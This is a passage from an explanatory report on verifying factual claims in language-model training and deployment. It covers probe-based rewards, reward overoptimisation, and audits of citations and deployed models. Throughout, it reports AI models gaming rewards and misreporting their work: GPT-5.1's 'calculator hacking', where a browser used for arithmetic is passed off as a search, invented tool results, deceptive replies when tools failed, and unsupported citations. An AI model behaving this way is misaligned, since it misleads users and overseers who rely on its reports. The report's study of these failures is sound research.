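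The main result, a 58 per cent reduction in false claims, is for the trained generator combined with probes that keep running after training. The probes choose among 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the system inserts the chosen response into the answer. Of the 58 points, 35 come from the effect of the inserted text on the rest of the answer, 13 from the corrections and retractions themselves, and 10 from the generator initially writing fewer false claims. Untrained Gemma, with the same probes and one response per flagged claim, reduced false claims by about 31 per cent.

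Without inserted corrections, the trained generator made 15.8 false claims per answer, compared with 17.5 before training. This drop is much smaller than the one reported for Binary RAR, but Gemma's answers still contained about 63 claims each, so the drop did not come from saying less. Gemini preferred these answers to the original model's in 50.9 per cent of comparisons. Inserting corrections sent the text off course in about 3 per cent of answers. One answer contained a correction to a detail of a real Supreme Court case, then a statement that the model knew of no such case, and then repeated retractions.

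Gemini supplied both the labels and the final grades, so any consistent errors it made would not show up in these results. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 of its outputs by hand but report no error rate. Gemma and Gemini also come from the same developer, which makes shared errors more likely.

The search-based labels improved on Gemma's own judgement. When untrained Gemma wrote 256 responses to each correctly flagged error, 34 per cent of the errors were fixed or properly retracted if the probes picked the response, compared with 22 per cent if Gemma rated the responses itself. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on Gemma's own ratings made it write more false claims, though the team did not repeat that run with the final set-up.

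### Whether the probes stayed accurate

After training, the probe that flags false claims caught about 61 per cent of the errors that Gemini found, down only slightly from 62 per cent before, and 88 per cent of its flags were right. But the generator earned no reward for avoiding flags, so this is a weak test of whether a generator would learn to exploit the probe. It is also unknown whether the 39 per cent of errors that the probe missed were the ones Gemma was most confident about. A verifier that uses search would be most useful for catching those errors.

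The evidence on the two reward probes is less direct. By Gemini's grading, the share of correctly flagged errors that the generator fixed or properly retracted rose from 17 to 52 per cent, which would be unlikely if the generator had only learned to fool the probes. The share reached 53 per cent after 60 steps, when nearly all the successes were retractions. As λ pushed the generator towards corrections, the share fell to about 31 per cent and then recovered. Over the last 300 steps, the share of errors fixed rose from 3 to 17 per cent.

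Prasad and colleagues also had the probes choose among 32 responses using the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, and the success rate hardly changed. Choosing among 32 responses raised the success rate from 17 to 31 per cent before training, but only from 52 to 55 per cent afterwards. The trained model's responses may have become too similar for the choice to matter, or the probes may have become worse at ranking them. The published results don't separate these explanations.

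Training also made Gemma abandon true claims that the system wrongly flagged. There are about 1.2 of these per answer, and Gemma kept 29 to 43 per cent of them before training and none afterwards. The reward rules give points for correcting or retracting a flagged claim but not for keeping it, and the reward probes were trained only on responses to claims that Gemini had marked as unsupported. A verifier that still searched could have found support for the true claim and rewarded Gemma for keeping it. The 58 per cent figure already counts these mistakes as new errors. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might also teach the generator to evade the probes.

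The table compares the three students. The second column gives the student's cost first and the teacher's second.

| Student | Cost | Agreement with teacher | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | $0.24 and $107 for 13,000 claims | Not reported | 74.7% balanced accuracy; GPT-4 75.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 23 and 104 seconds per answer | 79% on claims both extracted | 8.5% of verdicts wrong |
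| Gemma probes | $3,818 and $344,064 for 300 steps | 61% of errors caught, 88% of flags right | No error rate reported |

### How 95 per cent agreement can mislead

Suppose a teacher marks 600 of 1,000 ordinary answers as right and 400 as wrong, and a student gives the same verdict on 950. Forty of the disagreements follow no pattern. In the other ten, the generator has invented an archive reference, and the student gives these wrong answers its highest scores. The generator then writes several answers to each question and keeps the one the student scores highest. Assume that when none of those answers contains an invented reference, the chosen answer is right and the student and teacher agree on it.

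| Answers to choose from | Chosen answers that are wrong | Student agrees with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% |
| 8 | 8% | 92% |
| 32 | 28% | 72% |
| 128 | 72% | 28% |

The chance that at least one of n answers contains an invented reference is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Choosing among eight answers removes most of the errors, but choosing among 128 gives worse results than not choosing. The student does not change, so repeating the original test would still show 95 per cent agreement. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring answers more common at every step.

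### Overoptimisation in larger experiments

Researchers call this decline overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI with a set-up much like distillation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the truth and labelled pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels, and the researchers optimised a generator's answers against them. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. When the researchers picked the best of n answers, its score followed

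R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the generator's original distribution. The constant α reflects the initial gain and β the loss as optimisation continues, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

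Larger students and more labels led to better results, but students barely learned with fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but going over the same labels four times made no difference. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits direct alignment methods, such as DPO.

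A newer study asks how far a given number of labels can take a generator. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and students with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. If K is not the limit, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 11 per cent. Raising K well above log M adds no further gain and risks overoptimisation. These experiments concern general preferences, so the numbers may not carry over to factual verdicts.

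The theory assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without knowing anything about their quality. Its limits therefore don't apply to a method that keeps labelling the outputs the student currently scores highest.

### Bringing the tool back during training

None of these experiments tested whether consulting the original verifier during training would keep a factual student accurate, but doing so appears affordable. In a run like the one at Goodfire, using search to check 1 per cent of the responses would cost about $3,400, slightly less than running the probes. Together, the two would cost about 2 per cent as much as checking every response with search.

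Which responses a developer relabels matters more than how many. In the archive example, a random sample of 100 answers contains one invented reference on average, and 37 per cent of such samples contain none. But if each of the 100 answers had been selected from 32 candidates, about 28 would contain an invented reference. A developer who relabels the answers currently being selected would therefore see agreement fall from 95 to about 72 per cent, and could stop training or correct the student.

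Prasad and colleagues suggest sending a claim to a more expensive verifier when the probe's confidence is low. Sending a tenth of the responses would cost about $34,000, or roughly a ninth of the full search bill with the probes included. This would catch many borderline mistakes but miss the invented references, because the student assigns them high confidence. The probes' estimates matched the actual error rates on held-out outputs, but may not on a new kind of answer. The more expensive verifier therefore also needs to check some high-scoring cases.

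Another option is to retrain the student on new labels. This is supported by the result that fresh labels help more than repeated passes over old ones, but the student must still be able to tell good answers from bad. If it receives the evidence, it could learn to look for the archive reference in the search results, but if it receives only activations, it might learn to treat archive references as suspicious and reject real ones.

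Relabelling can't correct the teacher's errors. If the search keeps returning a page that wrongly gives Ghent as the answer, retraining will only make the student reward that mistake more consistently.

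## Reports and audits of deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, but developers and outside auditors have also studied deployed systems. One failure they found is directly relevant to tool-based rewards. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaved as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking.

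### How OpenAI measured calculator hacking

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for misbehaviour in a model before releasing it. Researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the replies for each known kind, and for deceptive behaviour it also reads the new model's private reasoning. After the release, the same graders assess real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can compare the misbehaviour they predicted with what occurred.

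Williams and colleagues say this audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. They give these rates per 100,000 replies for two later models.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates in the browser and behaves as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| States as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

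Calculator hacking occurred in about one GPT-5.4 reply in 2,800, three times the rate for GPT-5.2 and 21 times the forecast. This was the largest forecasting error in the study. Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They suspect a mismatch, since fixed, in the software that generated the replies. At the model's release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had described very significant increases in misbehaviour as unlikely, based partly on forecasts from an earlier version of the forecasting method.

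Because this behaviour is so rare, a few false alarms can distort the rate. If the grader wrongly flagged one ordinary reply in 10,000, it would add about 10 false alarms per 100,000, nearly the whole rate for GPT-5.2. The rise to 35.2 is harder to explain by false alarms because the same grading procedure covered both models. The sample also excludes business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files.

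Outsiders can look for calculator hacking without OpenAI's private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had GPT-5.1 write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Calculator hacking appeared about as often as in real use. The original conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have copied the behaviour from earlier replies.

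The cause is harder to establish because outsiders don't have the training records. Sheahan and Carroll say only that the model "learned to invoke search superficially", and Williams and colleagues don't describe a fault in training or a correction. A reward for making tool calls, like the calculator reward discussed earlier, could teach this habit. But the GPT-5.4 card lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that avoiding the need to cite web pages may also have played a part.

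### Why a tool call is not a check

Suppose someone asks a model where Odile Verstraeck, an invented chemist, was born and how old she was when she first published. The model replies that it looked her up, and that she was born in Ghent and first published at 22. The only browser call in the log is "1893 − 1871". The age is right, but the model never checked the birthplace. A reward that counts browser calls would score this answer the same as one based on a real search.

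A tool call counts as a check only if the query concerns the claim, the result bears on the claim, and the answer depends on the result. A person can judge the first two conditions by reading the full log. Testing the third requires altering the tool results, as Li and colleagues did with Themis.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a cruder test of this kind. OpenAI gave models tasks that required browsing, then disabled the tools or made them return error codes. The older o3 model gave deceptive responses 61 per cent of the time, and GPT-5's reasoning version 11 per cent. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish, so the test shows that this training worked on familiar cases. It is weaker evidence of how GPT-5 responds when the browser works but returns nothing useful.

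A verifier with a browser can fail in the same way if it runs an irrelevant search and then judges from memory. Its log shows a search, but its verdict has no more support than that of a verifier without a browser.

### Web-connected graders at OpenAI

OpenAI measures factual errors by having a language model with web access check replies. For GPT-5, the model looked for major and minor errors in replies to prompts representative of real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's reasoning version had a 65 per cent lower share of wrong claims than o3 and 78 per cent fewer replies with at least one major error. The faster version had reductions of 26 and 44 per cent on the same measures compared with GPT-4o.

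People independently assessed claims that the grader had extracted, and agreed with its verdicts 75 per cent of the time. How good that is depends on what share of the claims were false. If the people and the grader each called a tenth of the claims false at random, they would agree 82 per cent of the time. If each called half of them false at random, they would agree 50 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent would show real skill. The card doesn't give the share of false claims, the number of claims checked, the model behind the grader, or whether the people could search the web.

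OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. That fits the earlier results for SAFE, but here the company that built the grader also judged the disagreements.

The card gives more detail on the procedure for public test questions, in which o3 lists the factual claims in an answer. Other instances of o3 check these claims in groups of ten, using the prompt, the whole answer and up to three web searches per claim. They mark each claim true, false or unsure, and give a link, an excerpt and an explanation, so a person could confirm that a search was relevant to the claim. By this measure, GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3.

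o3 was grading its own answers here as well as GPT-5's. If it tends to accept its own mistakes, its measured error rate is too low and GPT-5's real advantage is larger than reported. The bias could run the other way if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 against a similar grader, because GPT-5 would then have learned to avoid the errors that such a grader catches and kept the others. The card says that a sycophancy score served as a training reward, but doesn't say whether a factual grader did.

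OpenAI ran these tests with GPT-5's browser on and off. Comparing the results can show how much searching helps the model that writes the answers, but not how much it helps the grader, which had a browser both times. To measure that, OpenAI would have to grade the same answers with the grader's browser off and compare both sets of verdicts with known facts.

In Williams and colleagues' study, the graders' "fabricated facts" category covers claims that the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue. If GPT-5.4 wrongly states that Verstraeck was born in Ghent and its reasoning shows no doubt, the graders have no sign of the error to find. A web-connected grader is still needed to catch such errors.

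The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour found none in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, but it was designed to detect only kinds that occur in at least one reply in 35,000. That threshold assumes that the audit detects any kind that appears ten times in the replies examined. A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

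### Real pages that do not support the claim

Outside auditors can't see a model's reasoning or its training, but they can open the pages it cites. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, did this for ten search-connected models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They asked each model 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities and collected 112,000 responses with about 1.27 million citations. After downloading the cited pages, they could evaluate 761,495 of these citations.

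GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the citations by comparing each citing sentence with the cited page and scoring the match from 1 to 5. Seo and colleagues counted a score of 1 or 2 as a failure. By this standard, 30.6 per cent of the citations failed. The rate ranged from 12.3 per cent for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9 per cent for the worst model, and was 42.3 per cent for GPT-5. All the pages existed, so a reward that checked only for existence would have credited about 233,000 citations that misreport their source or attach a claim that isn't in it.

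The cited sources don't support these claims, but some of the claims may still be true. For example, a model might correctly state Verstraeck's birthplace from its training but cite a page that doesn't mention it. The audit therefore can't measure the share of claims that are false, or the share of errors that a verifier would also make.

Seo and colleagues tested the judge on 200 examples for each of its classification tasks, with three human annotators per example. They report a Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Like CAPA, kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so it is more informative than OpenAI's raw 75 per cent. That figure would give a kappa of 0.5 if people and grader each called half of the claims false, but only about 0.2 if each called a fifth false.

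The missing pages are a bigger problem. Seo and colleagues call their rates conservative because downloads failed most often on forums, which are the least suitable sources for many questions. That makes sense for their separate measure of source suitability, which found that 27.1 per cent of citations were to the wrong type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. It is less convincing for the measure of whether sources support the claims attributed to them, since a model can report a forum post accurately. The failure rate for the whole set could be anywhere from 18 per cent, if all the omitted citations were sound, to 58 per cent, if they all failed.

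Some failures could also come from downloads that worked. Most citations were either fully supported or had no basis in the page. Seo and colleagues think models tend either to use a source or to ignore it, but a download that returned an incomplete or later version of the page would also make a supported claim look invented.

Seo and colleagues write that up to 96 per cent of users see at least one misleading citation, though another passage puts the figure at up to 90 per cent. The responses had about seven evaluable citations each. If 30.6 per cent of citations fail independently, 92 per cent of responses with seven citations will contain at least one failure, so the figure for users adds little to the failure rate for individual citations.

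The Haiku model reported its sources much more accurately than GPT-5 but chose unsuitable ones more often, 30.1 per cent of the time compared with 8.0 per cent. A verifier that checked only whether the page supports the claim would have passed the 19.8 per cent of citations whose only fault was an unsuitable source.

Models from the same company had similar profiles, and Seo and colleagues suspect that the companies' search systems are the reason. But companies also differ in how they train their models and in the hidden instructions they add, which could also explain the similarity. Separating these causes would require running the same model with several search engines, which the companies' products don't usually allow.

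### Three judges for the same video citations

Users are less likely to check a video than a web page because it takes longer. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,109 medical, economic and general questions and told it to support its claims with YouTube videos. This produced 11,943 claim-video pairs. Three language models judged each pair from the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

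| Judge | Unsupported claims, by subject | Most common fault | Agreement with two human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8–6.0% | Detail not in the video | 90.2% and 95.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7–6.5% | Detail not in the video | 80.4% and 90.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2–18.7% | Overstatement | 82.4% and 94.1% |

All three judges gave the same verdict on 87.7 per cent of the pairs, but GPT-5.2 found two to three times as many unsupported claims as the others. Much of the difference comes from what each judge counted as exaggeration rather than summary. Gemini 3 Flash might have been lenient because it was judging a model from its own family, but Grok, which comes from another company, found about as few unsupported claims.

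The human checks don't show which rate is closest to the truth. Each annotator checked a separate sample of about 100 claims, half of which Gemini 3 Flash had marked as unsupported. In one sample, the annotator found no mistakes among the 50 claims Gemini had passed. With so few claims, the true share of missed problems could still be almost 6 per cent, about as large as the whole rate Gemini reported.

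The judges also lacked some of the evidence. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the video itself for about 1,000 pairs, half of them previously marked as unsupported. The number of unsupported verdicts fell by about 125, or a quarter, and some decisions relied on what appeared on screen. A verifier that reads only transcripts would likewise penalise true claims that the pictures support.

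Outright contradictions made up only 4 to 19 per cent of the unsupported claims, depending on the judge and subject. Typical faults were precise figures or names that were not in the video, and conclusions stronger than the speaker's. A verifier that rejects only contradictions, like the one in Binary RAR, would accept most of the unsupported claims if the video were its only evidence.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello can't tell whether Gemini picked the wrong video or misreported the right one, because they saw only the finished answers. They suspect that Gemini added details from memory. The rates apply to Gemini when it has been told to find supporting videos, and it may cite videos more or less carefully without that instruction.

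Neither audit compared its systems with the same models without search, so the failure rates don't show whether search made the answers more or less accurate. Naboulsi found that models answering from memory often invent citations, so citations would be a poor basis for that comparison. An auditor would have to ask the same questions with search on and off, then check the claims against sources that the models' searches did not supply.
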